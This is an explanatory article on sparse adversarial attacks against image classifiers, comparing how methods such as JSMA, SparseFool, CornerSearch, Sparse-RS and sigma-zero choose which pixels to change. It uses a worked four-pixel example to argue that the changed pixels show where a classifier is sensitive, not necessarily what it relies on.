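# Where sparse adversarial attacks place their pixels, and what the locations show about an image classifier

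## Sparse attacks, saliency maps and the difference between reliance and sensitivity

A sparse adversarial attack makes an image classifier err by changing only a few pixels of a picture. Each of those pixels may change a lot, for instance from black to white. Researchers often read the positions of the changed pixels as a map of what the classifier relies on. Saliency maps also mark pixels as important, but they are calculated differently and measure something different. The two can disagree even when the image has only four pixels.

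### Class scores, the margin and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of small filters whose weights are learned from labelled pictures. The last layer gives each class a score, or logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier is right while the margin is positive, and an attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. Changing a pixel can reduce the margin by lowering the correct class's score or by raising a rival's, so a pixel that has no effect on the correct class's score can still be useful to an attacker.

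An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported such pictures for deep networks, with changes that a person could hardly see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is the linear nature of the networks. Earlier explanations had attributed them to nonlinearity and overfitting. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish a targeted attack, which aims at one particular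 wrong label, from an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label.

### The L0 count, the support and the values

Carlini and Wagner list three widely used measures of the size of a change to an image. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the L0 count is the number of changed positions, however large each change is. A sparse attack limits the L0 count.

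Changes to a colour image can be counted in pixels or in colour values, because each pixel holds a red, a green and a blue value. Turning 30 black pixels white changes 30 pixels, or 90 colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs, as do Croce and Hein (2019) in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* that many attacks count colour values instead. The choice affects the map of changed positions as well as the reported count, because a budget of 30 colour values can cover anything from 10 pixels changed in all three colours to 30 pixels changed in one colour each.

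A sparse attack has to choose which pixels to change and what to change them to. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) represents the state of an attack as the set of changed pixels, called the support, together with their new values. These values can be anything within the valid range, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity). Studies of location keep the support and usually drop the values. This loses information, because the meaning of a changed pixel's position depends on whether the attack blotted out something in the picture or painted in something new.

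### Gradient saliency, gradient times input and class activation maps

A saliency map scores every pixel in an image by its estimated importance to the classifier's output. The oldest kind for deep networks is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance, and used such a model to approximate the network near a given image. The pixel's weight is then the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. The map shows the absolute value of this derivative or, for colour images, the largest absolute value among the three channels. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted high scores as marking the pixels that need the least change to move the class score the most,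 which nearly describes an attack. Liu, Du and colleagues note in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) that the vector used as an explanation is also, with its sign reversed, the most effective direction for a small attack. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), normal training yields noisy gradient maps, while adversarial training (training on attacked images) yields sparse ones, because in its usual L∞ form it acts as a penalty on the summed absolute gradients and so drives many of them towards zero.

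Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's current value and keeps the sign. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model but can fail in a network, because the function may be flat at the current input. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network in which two inputs of −1 produce an output of 0.1, while two inputs of 0 would produce 0.5. Both gradients are zero at −1, so the product is zero even though the inputs changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires more generally that if a picture and a baseline differ in one feature and receive different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this requirement. The baseline is the input that represents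 "nothing there", and in gradient times input it is always zero.

Class activation maps work on a coarser grid. A convolutional network ends in a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each cell records how strongly some visual pattern appears in that part of the picture. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses networks in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of these maps, totalled over all cells. Computing the weighted sum separately for each cell gives the class activation map (CAM), whose values add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to networks that do not compute their class scores this way. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over the cells to get that map's weight. It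 then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. When the grid is stretched over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 256 pixels, so the map describes the neighbourhood of an attacked pixel rather than the pixel itself. Each map also covers only one class and does not show evidence that would favour a rival class.

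### From "the attack changed it" to "the network relies on it"

For years, researchers have inferred that a network relies on the pixels that a sparse attack changes. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) found that the changes to animal photographs were concentrated around "important" areas such as the head. However, they found no consistent pattern of eyes, ears or noses, and in many cases changes were spread over other parts of the picture. A later thesis on the same attack, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), says that one reason to study sparse changes is that they are localised and can reveal important parts of the image. Heshmati and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their attack on deep neural networks (DNNs) "highlights critical regions from the DNN's perspective".

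One interpretation of a changed pixel, which these researchers favour, is that the network relies on it, meaning that its decision depends on what the pixel now shows and would be weaker without it. Another is that the network is merely sensitive to the pixel, meaning that some other value would change the decision, whether or not the present value matters. Modas and colleagues describe cases that fit this second interpretation better. When small pictures of birds were changed so that the network classified them as "plane", the changes seemed to sketch a plane's wings, tail or turbine, none of which was in the original picture.

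The position may instead be a by-product of the search, with the attack's rules or chance determining where the changes fall. One version of Croce and Hein's attack cannot change a pixel whose colour matches its neighbours along a row or a column, so it leaves plain sky unchanged regardless of the network. Heshmati and colleagues find the regions they call critical using an attack with a penalty that favours changing adjacent pixels together.

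The distinction between reliance and sensitivity is older than most of these attacks. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrated it with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds more in the second investment, because its coefficient is larger. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, $105,000 against $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call ranking by coefficient local attribution, and name adversarial perturbations as an application of it. Ranking by contribution is global attribution, which is what people usually want from an explanation. They add that the two tasks converge when the model is linear, but their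 own example is linear and the two rankings are still opposite.

The same confusion between reliance and sensitivity arises in other fields. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, gives the example of sin(a) + cos(b) at a = b = 0. The output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine, but the derivative is 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that plain gradients are unsuitable for explaining how much a feature contributed to a prediction, because they measure how sensitive the output is to changes in that feature.

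### A classifier with four pixels

Suppose a linear classifier takes four greyscale pixels, each between 0 and 1, and has margin w·x + b, with weights w = (2.0, 1.5, −2.2, 0.5) and constant b = −0.75. For the picture x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.0, 1.0), the margin is 1.80 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.50 − 0.75 = 1.70, which is positive, so the classifier is right.

A pixel's attack gain is the largest drop in the margin that an attacker can cause by changing that pixel alone within its allowed range. If the pixel's weight is positive, the attacker sets the pixel to 0, and the gain is the weight times the pixel's current value. If the weight is negative, the attacker sets the pixel to 1, and the gain is the absolute value of the weight times the difference between 1 and the pixel's current value.

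| Pixel | Present value | Gradient (weight) | Gradient times input | Attacker's best value | Attack gain | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −2.2 | 0.00 | 1 | 2.20 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Ranking the pixels by gradient size gives the order 3, 1, 2, 4. Ranking them by contribution, which here is gradient times input, gives 1, 4, 2, 3, and ranking them by attack gain gives 3, 1, 4, 2. The three rankings differ even though the model has no hidden layers or curvature and every number in the table is exact.

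The strongest one-pixel attack whitens pixel 3, which is black, adds nothing to the margin and therefore ranks last by contribution. Its large negative weight means that brightness there would be strong evidence for the rival class. Someone who saw only the attack's support would conclude that the classifier relies on pixel 3, but the table shows only that the classifier is sensitive to it. The same conclusion would be correct for pixel 1, which contributes 1.80, more than the whole margin, so blackening it also flips the label. In any linear model with a black baseline, attack gain equals contribution wherever the weight is positive, and the two differ only where the attack adds evidence for the rival class.

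Changing either pixel 1 or pixel 3 alone is enough, so the returned position also depends on the search. For the same classifier and picture, a program that tests pixels from left to right and stops at the first success returns pixel 1, while one that compares all four returns pixel 3.

Pixel 2 shows how the valid brightness range limits a pixel's effect. Its gradient is three times that of pixel 4, but it is already nearly black, so darkening it fully lowers the margin by only 0.15. To flip the label on its own, it would have to drop to about −1.03, which is below the valid range. Modas and colleagues found the same problem on a full-size network, with an earlier attack that ignored the valid range. On VGG-16, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled the classifier almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. After they clipped the pixels to valid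 values, its success rate fell to 13%.

Measured reliance depends on which pixel value counts as absence. Pixel 3 contributes nothing if that value is black, but against a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 the contributions become 0.80, −0.60, 1.10 and 0.25, and pixel 3 moves from last place to first. This choice arises in practice because many networks receive pictures from which the software has already subtracted the average, so an input of zero means an average colour, not black. A classifier may also reasonably rely on darkness. Ancona and colleagues note that the lack of strokes in the middle of a handwritten digit could be a good clue that it is a zero. A claim of reliance therefore needs a stated baseline, chosen before looking at the attack. The attack itself has no baseline and uses whichever legal value does the most damage. In the example, turning pixel 3 grey leaves the margin at 0.60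 and the label correct, and only a value near white flips the label.

### Attack gain in a real network

A network's gradient with respect to a pixel changes as the pixel's value changes, and a sparse attack changes that value by a large amount. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which a feature can be irrelevant to a function: the function ignores the feature everywhere, ignores it in some neighbourhood of the current input, or has a zero derivative with respect to it at that input. Each sense implies the next, but not the reverse. A blank spot on a gradient map establishes only the third and weakest sense, so turning a pixel there white may still change the label.

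The direct remedy is to change the pixel and measure the new scores. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack begins this way. For every pixel, it makes eight copies of the picture, each with that pixel set to a different extreme colour, in which red, green and blue are each fully on or off. It then ranks the copies by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong class. This measures attack gain directly, though only for extreme colours, and takes eight runs of the network per pixel, or 8,192 runs for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

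Gradient-based attacks predict the effect of changing each pixel instead of measuring it, by multiplying the pixel's gradient by the largest helpful change still available to it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the error of this prediction is at most proportional to the curvature of the margin along that pixel. In a linear model the curvature is zero, which is why the table above is exact. In practice the error is large. The paper's experiment stopped a search partway through and compared predicted with true changes in the margin for every pixel not yet in the support. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine networks trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and taken from RobustBench, a public collection of attack-resistant models. It was between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks, and −0.09 on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. These pictures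 had already been changed by the search, and the first pixel of an attack may be easier to predict. On the four attack-resistant ImageNet networks, the gradient was much better at ranking pixels already in the support by their contribution. Its rank correlation with the true contributions was 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for candidates to add.

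## Choosing an attack: which pixels each method favours

No practical attack is guaranteed to find the smallest set of pixels that changes a label. Every attack uses a shortcut that favours certain positions for reasons that have little to do with the network.

### Why finding the smallest set is NP-hard

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, which form about 9.3 trillion different sets of five, but the number of sets alone doesn't make the smallest attack hard to find. In the linear classifier with four pixels, ranking the pixels by attack gain and changing them from the top until the margin is negative gives the smallest attack. This works because each pixel has the same effect regardless of the other pixels' values.

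Hidden layers remove that independence. Suppose a picture is all black and a network has one hidden unit for each of several overlapping groups of pixels. A unit outputs 1 while its group is black and 0 once any pixel in the group turns white. If the margin is the sum of these outputs minus 0.5, the label changes only when every group contains a white pixel. The smallest attack is then the smallest set of pixels that includes at least one from every group. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Modas and colleagues give this hardness as a reason to approximate, as do Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) in *σ-zero*.

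The approximations return very different supports. In 2019, Croce and Hein ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 test pictures. The median number of changed pixels was 2 for their own CornerSearch, 11 for the L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner, 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA. Most of the pixels in a typical JSMA support were therefore not needed to change the label.

### Proposing a support and accepting it

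The November 2026 paper *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every pixel-sparse attack as a local search. At each step, a proposal rule uses the current set of perturbed pixels and their values to generate a candidate set with new values, and an acceptance rule decides whether the candidate replaces the current set. The proposal rule therefore determines which pixels the attack tries. If the attack accepts every candidate, the final positions mostly reflect the proposal rule, but if it accepts only candidates that lower the margin or a similar loss, they also depend on the network's actual response.

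The paper illustrates the difference with a simple model. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and the attack may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of those to be helpful. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every random set of pixels succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps.

In the same model, the search stops as soon as it has 10 helpful pixels, so the other 10 pixels in its support do nothing. Real attacks that always change a fixed number of pixels can also leave idle pixels in their supports. To remove these before mapping positions, an analyst can restore the changed pixels one at a time and keep each one restored if the picture still gets the wrong label.

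### JSMA and the adversarial saliency map

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It calculates the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel, and combines these derivatives into an adversarial saliency map for a chosen target class. Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, write the score of pixel i for target t as follows, where F_j is the output for class j:

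S(x, t)[i] = 0, if ∂F_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i > 0

S(x, t)[i] = |∂F_t/∂x_i| · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|, otherwise

JSMA scores a pixel above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), a separate map covers pixels to darken, and the attack removes each pixel from the search after changing it. Carlini and Wagner note that JSMA sets each chosen pixel straight to 0 or 255. The original version scores pixels in pairs, which makes it slow on large images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Papernot and colleagues reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

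JSMA picks different pixels depending on whether it brightens or darkens them. Suppose the four-pixel classifier has two classes, where the correct class's score is half the margin and the rival's is minus half the margin. The brightening map then gives a positive score only to pixel 3, the only pixel with a negative weight. The darkening map ranks the other pixels in the order 1, 2, 4, even though pixel 2 has a smaller attack gain than pixel 4, because JSMA ranks pixels by slope and ignores how far each one can still move.

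The pixel ranking can also depend on whether the map uses probabilities or logits. Probabilities add up to one, so a rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others. The two factors in the formula are then equal, and the map ranks pixels by the target's gradient alone. With logits, the two factors can differ, which can change the ranking.

FastJSMA replaces JSMA's full set of derivatives with two gradients, one for suppressing the current class and one for exciting the others. On CIFAR-10 it takes only 2.9% of JSMA's processing time. Gao and colleagues call FastJSMA mathematically equivalent to JSMA, but it adds the two gradients where JSMA multiplies its two factors, so a pixel can rank high on one gradient alone. FastJSMA also multiplies the suppression gradient by the number of classes, which favours pixels that weaken the current class. Because of these differences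 in how the two attacks rank pixels, an analyst should not pool their positions.

### SparseFool: the steepest coordinate first

SparseFool approximates the decision boundary near the picture as flat. It begins with DeepFool, an older attack that spreads a small change over the whole picture, to find a nearby point on the boundary. At that point it computes the boundary's normal vector w, which is the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score. It then works through these steps:

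1. Find the coordinate with the largest absolute value in w. In a colour picture, a coordinate is one colour value of one pixel.
2. Change that coordinate by the amount needed to reach the flat boundary, and cut the change off at the limit of the valid range.
3. If the picture has not reached the boundary, exclude this coordinate and go on to the next largest.
4. If the picture has reached the flat boundary but the network still gives the correct label, compute a new boundary point and start again.

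This order arises because Modas and colleagues replace the L0 problem with that of minimising the sum of the absolute changes. For a flat boundary, that sum is smallest when all the change goes into the steepest coordinate. To change the fewest coordinates, an attack would instead rank them by attack gain, which is slope times available range. SparseFool checks the range only after it has chosen a coordinate, so it can select steep coordinates that have almost no room to move. In the four-pixel classifier, it would try pixel 2 before pixel 4.

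The attack also has a setting, λ, that controls how far beyond the boundary it aims. Modas and colleagues used 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10. Higher values make the attack faster and more successful but change more pixels, so comparing positions across pictures requires the same λ throughout.

### Carlini-Wagner L0: pruning a dense solution

The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with every pixel free to change and narrows the set. It runs their L2 attack, finds the pixels that have little effect on the output, and freezes them at their original values. It then repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails, and returns the last successful result, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set as minimal but possibly not minimum, because freezing other pixels early on might have left a smaller set.

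According to *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), the attack decides which pixels matter by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the change the L2 attack made to it. The L2 attack makes small changes to many pixels, so this test favours pixels that have a strong effect when they change a little. In the four-pixel classifier, the shortest change that brings the margin to zero darkens pixel 1 by 0.34, pixel 2 by 0.10 and pixel 4 by 0.09, and brightens pixel 3 by 0.38. Multiplied by the weights, these changes lower the margin by 0.68, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.83 for pixels 1 to 4. If the attack freezes one pixel per round, it freezes pixel 4 first, although pixel 4's attack gain is more than three times that of pixel 2. It then freezes pixel 2 and then pixel 1, leaving pixel 3.

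Some attacks that see only the predicted label also work by pruning. They start from a picture that the network already gets wrong and restore pixels from the original picture as long as the label stays wrong. The final support can only contain positions where the two pictures differed, and the surviving pixels keep the starting picture's values. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler to choose the order and size of the groups of pixels to restore. On a fixed set of test pictures, the median support fell from 165 colour values to 23 after the scheduler trained on 40 pictures. The restoration schedule alone can therefore determine whether most of the positions appear on the map.

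### The one-pixel attack: differential evolution

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, search without gradients. A candidate for a one-pixel change consists of five numbers: two coordinates and a red, a green and a blue value. The attack begins with 400 candidates, whose positions it draws uniformly over the picture and whose colours it draws from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey. Differential evolution, a general optimisation method, then produces 400 new candidates per round by combining three existing ones:

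new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

Here a, b and c are randomly chosen candidates from the current round. (The paper prints a plus sign between b and c, but says it uses the usual formula, which has a minus.) Each new candidate replaces one old candidate only if it scores better. The score is the probability of the target class in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In the ImageNet experiments it is the probability of the true class, and lower is better. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 trials, and stops early when the probability passes a threshold.

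The starting positions are equally likely to fall anywhere in the picture, but later ones are more likely to fall in some areas than others. The attack calculates new coordinates from old ones, which works best where neighbouring pixels have similar effects. Candidates therefore reach a large vulnerable area more easily than a single vulnerable pixel surrounded by harmless ones. If the software moves candidates that land outside the picture to the nearest valid pixel, border pixels also receive extra trials.

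A one-pixel map also covers only the minority of pictures for which changing one pixel was enough to fool the network. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues succeeded on between 22.6% and 35.2% of pictures, depending on the network.

### CornerSearch: testing every pixel alone

CornerSearch begins by testing every pixel in eight extreme colours. It ranks these one-pixel changes separately for each wrong class, and once more for any wrong class. If one change is enough to cause a misclassification, the attack stops.

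If no single change alters the label, the attack combines changes from the top of a ranking. Croce and Hein used the top N = 100 and drew the change at rank i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², which makes the top change 199 times as likely as the last. For each ranking, they tried 1,000 random combinations of two changes, then 1,000 of three, and so on, up to 50 changes on the small pictures. The attack returns the first combination that alters the label.

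CornerSearch favours pixels that are powerful on their own and misses pixels that matter only in combination. Its ranked list of changes can include the same pixel up to eight times, in different colours, so 100 changes may cover as few as 13 pixels. The initial test is useful for location studies because it measures actual scores across the whole picture, and an analyst can keep all of these measurements, not just the few pixels in the final support. Larger pictures require more runs of the network, and a 224 by 224 picture needs 401,408 before the attack tries any combination. In Croce and Hein's tests on ImageNet pictures of that size, CornerSearch took 953 seconds per picture and SparseFool took 17.

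### The sigma-map: limiting changes by local variation

The pixels that the plain version of CornerSearch changes are often easy to see, particularly on a flat background. Croce and Hein therefore built a second version with a sigma-map, which limits each pixel's change according to how much the surrounding pixels vary.

For colour channel j of pixel i, they take the pixel and its left and right neighbours and calculate the standard deviation of the three values, σ_ij^(x). They do the same with the neighbours above and below to get σ_ij^(y). The entry in the sigma-map is the square root of the smaller one:

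σ_ij = √min(σ_ij^(x), σ_ij^(y))

In a colour picture, the new value must have the form

y_ij = (1 + λ_i σ_ij) x_ij, with −κ ≤ λ_i ≤ κ

and must stay between 0 and 1. Each pixel has a single λ_i for all three channels, so the attack mostly changes brightness and leaves the colour roughly as it was. In a greyscale picture the rule is y_i = x_i + λ_i σ_i. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and Croce and Hein used 0.8 for MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. CornerSearch then tests two versions of each pixel, at +κ and −κ, in place of the eight extreme colours.

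The attack cannot change a pixel in a flat area, because the horizontal and vertical standard deviations are both zero. It also cannot change a pixel on a vertical edge if the values are constant from top to bottom, because the smaller standard deviation is then zero. The same holds for a horizontal edge if the values are constant from left to right.

For example, take a grey pixel of 0.2 whose left neighbour is 0.2 and whose right neighbour is 0.8. The horizontal standard deviation is 0.28. If the pixels above and below are both 0.2, the vertical standard deviation is zero and the pixel stays at 0.2. If the edge runs diagonally, so that one of the vertical neighbours is also 0.8, the entry is √0.28, or about 0.53. With κ = 0.8, the pixel can then change by up to 0.43, which allows any value from 0 to 0.63 within the valid range.

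Because the colour rule multiplies the current value, it also leaves zeros unchanged, so a completely black pixel cannot change even in a busy area. With κ = 0.4, any colour value can change only by less than a third of its current size.

These limits depend only on the picture, so the attack leaves a uniform sky unchanged even if the network bases its decisions on the sky. The plain L0 version has no such limits, and in Croce and Hein's examples it changes pixels in uniform backgrounds. The plain version is therefore the better test of whether a network is sensitive to background.

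The search method affects the support even under the same sigma-map. Croce and Hein also combined the map with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and moves the result back within the limits. That version always uses its whole budget of pixels, while CornerSearch mostly uses only a few.

### Sparse-RS: uniform random swaps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) uses random search and needs only the network's scores. It keeps the number of changed pixels fixed. At each step, it swaps some of them for pixels chosen uniformly at random, gives each new pixel a random extreme colour, and accepts the result only if the loss falls.

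Every unchanged pixel is equally likely to be tried, whether or not it lies on an edge, on an object or where the gradient is steep. This attack builds in fewer assumptions about position than any other here, but it is still more likely to keep pixels that do damage in many colours. A pixel that helps the attack in only one of the eight extreme colours will fail most of its trials, while one that helps in all eight will pass every trial.

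The number of pixels swapped at once also affects which pixels the attack ends up with. In the runs for *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* on attack-resistant networks, the attack began by replacing 80% of the support in one step, and this share shrank over time. With a budget of 20 pixels, it first replaces 16 at once and accepts or rejects them together, so a useless pixel can enter alongside useful ones and stay until the end.

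### Sparse-PGD: a learned mask

Sparse-PGD, by Zhong and Liu, uses gradients and a mask. An earlier gradient-based attack, Croce and Hein's PGD0, takes a gradient step on all pixels and then keeps the k pixels with the largest useful movement within the valid range. According to Zhong and Liu, PGD0 easily gets stuck. Sparse-PGD separates where to change the picture from what to change it to. It writes the change as p ⊙ m, where p holds a trial change for every pixel, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position.

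Gradient methods cannot directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack also gives every pixel a continuous score. The k pixels with the highest scores form the support. At each step, the attack moves the scores in proportion to the loss gradient times the trial change in p, then picks the top k again. It updates the trial changes using only the sign of the gradient. If the support stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

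A pixel's chance of entering the mask depends on its current trial change. One version of the attack updates the trial changes only for pixels already in the mask. Pixels that have never been in the mask keep their random starting values, so a vulnerable pixel with an unlucky starting value may never enter. A second version updates the trial changes for all pixels, which explores more widely. Both versions accept every step whether or not it helps, so the final positions follow the gradient even where the gradient is misleading.

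Zhong and Liu combine sparse-PGD with a random search into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which has become the usual test of resistance to sparse attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes a sequence that includes Sparse-RS and both versions of sparse-PGD, in which later attacks run only on pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. A single map from the ensemble would mix pixels chosen by several selection rules, and those for the harder pictures would come from the later attacks. Location studies should therefore record which attack produced each set of pixels.

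### Sigma-zero: a smooth version of the count

Sigma-zero (2025) has no connection with the sigma-map. It replaces the L0 count, which gradient methods cannot minimise, with a smooth approximation. For a change δ_i to each colour value, Cinà and colleagues add up

δ_i² / (δ_i² + 0.001)

The attack minimises a sum with one term for each input value, together with a loss that is positive until the label changes. Each term in the sum is zero for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. After every step, the attack also resets changes smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the attack is succeeding and falls while it is failing.

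The attack's first step rules out many positions, although later steps can bring a pixel back. The attack scales the gradient so that its steepest component is 1, then takes a step of size 1. It keeps the change to a colour value only if the value's slope is at least 30% of the steepest and the value has room to move by at least 0.3. In the four-pixel classifier, pixels 1 and 3 meet both conditions. Pixel 2 is steep enough but can darken by only 0.1, and pixel 4 can darken fully but has only 23% of the steepest slope.

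Once the label is wrong, the smooth count pushes smaller changes towards zero more strongly than larger ones, so the attack favours colour values that can change a lot. Each colour value is counted separately, so three changes in one pixel count the same as three changes in different pixels. A study that counts changed pixels should therefore merge the three colour channels first.

### GRS: gradient proposals with a check

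Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack introduced in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, starts with random pixels and swaps them as Sparse-RS does, but it uses the gradient to make some swaps more likely. For each pixel i outside the support, it calculates an add score:

Φ_i = Σ_c max(−g_ic (1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic)

Here g_ic is the gradient of the margin for colour channel c, and x_ic is the current value. For each channel, the formula takes the larger of the predicted benefits of moving to 1 and moving to 0. The add score therefore predicts the attack gain, and this prediction is exact for the four-pixel classifier. For a pixel already in the support, the drop score estimates how much its current change contributes.

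GRS draws pixels at random, weighted by their scores. It rescales the add scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then gives a pixel with score z a weight of exp(z/4). A pixel two standard deviations above the average is therefore only 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. GRS follows the drop scores more closely, with a divisor of 1 instead of 4, because they are often more reliable. It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient. It accepts a swap only if the actual loss falls, and does not retry a pixel until it has accepted a swap.

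The attack's bias toward high-gradient pixels varies between networks. On CIFAR-10, about 3% to 5% of the proposed additions fell on the top 1% of pixels by add score. On three attack-resistant convolutional networks for ImageNet, 18% to 24% did, because a few pixels had extremely high scores. The same attack with the same settings can therefore return more concentrated positions on one network than on another, partly because the positions it proposes are more concentrated.

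The acceptance check corrects many of the gradient's mistakes. In the paper's experiments, removing it raised the share of pictures that survived the attack by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points across five CIFAR-10 settings.

### Group-sparse attacks: a penalty on blocks

Group-sparse attacks gather their changes into blocks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, slide a square window over the picture to divide it into groups, and add a penalty equal to the sum of the groups' L2 lengths:

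g(Δ) = Σ_{p,q} ‖Δ_{G_p,q}‖₂

where Δ is the change to the whole picture and G_p,q is the block in row p and column q. A change of 0.3 and a change of 0.4 cost √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 if they fall in the same block, but 0.7 if they fall in different blocks. The penalty makes it cheaper to add a change to a block that already has one than to open a new block.

During the search, the attack multiplies the changes in each block by 1 − τ/(ρℓ), or by zero if this is negative, where ℓ is the length of the block's change and τ and ρ are settings. This removes all the changes in a block if ℓ is small enough, but every pixel in the remaining blocks can stay changed, even if it has little effect by itself. In one ImageNet example from Xu and colleagues, which uses blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, the attack makes the classifier label a picture of an ostrich "unicycle" by changing a few blocks that follow the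 shape of a unicycle's frame.

The attacker chooses the size of the blocks and the distance between them. If the blocks do not overlap, their borders also determine where one group of changes ends and another begins. Clustering in the results is therefore no evidence that the network's vulnerable pixels are clustered. The attack can show which blocks were enough for it to succeed at the chosen size. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that the positions their attack selects are easier to interpret, based on a score that compares them with saliency maps.

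Other attacks fix the shape of the region they change. Sparse-RS has one version for square patches and another for frames around the picture. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the frame version changes a border two pixels wide, so the attacker's choice of a frame determines the position of every changed pixel.

### The four-pixel classifier under different limits

The four-pixel classifier, whose margin starts at 1.70, illustrates how limiting the change to each pixel affects the support. Suppose first that no pixel may change by more than 0.5. Pixel 3 can then lower the margin by 1.10 and pixel 1 by 1.00. No single pixel can bring the margin below zero, and pixels 1 and 3 are the only pair that can.

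A different attack might drop that cap but forbid all changes in flat areas. If pixel 3 lies in a uniform black patch of a larger picture, this attack has to blacken pixel 1 instead, even though the weights are the same and pixel 3 still has the largest attack gain.

| Limit on changes | Smallest successful support | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid value | Pixel 3 (pixel 1 also works) | −0.50 (−0.10) |
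| At most 0.5 per pixel | Pixels 3 and 1 | −0.40 |
| No changes in flat areas | Pixel 1 | −0.10 |
| Both limits | None | 0.30 at best |

Someone who saw only the third result might conclude that the network is insensitive to the flat patch. The real sigma-map limits both the size and position of changes, so it most closely resembles the last row. If an attack using this map fails on a picture, the picture may still be easy to attack in a place the map excludes.

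### Matching the attack to the question

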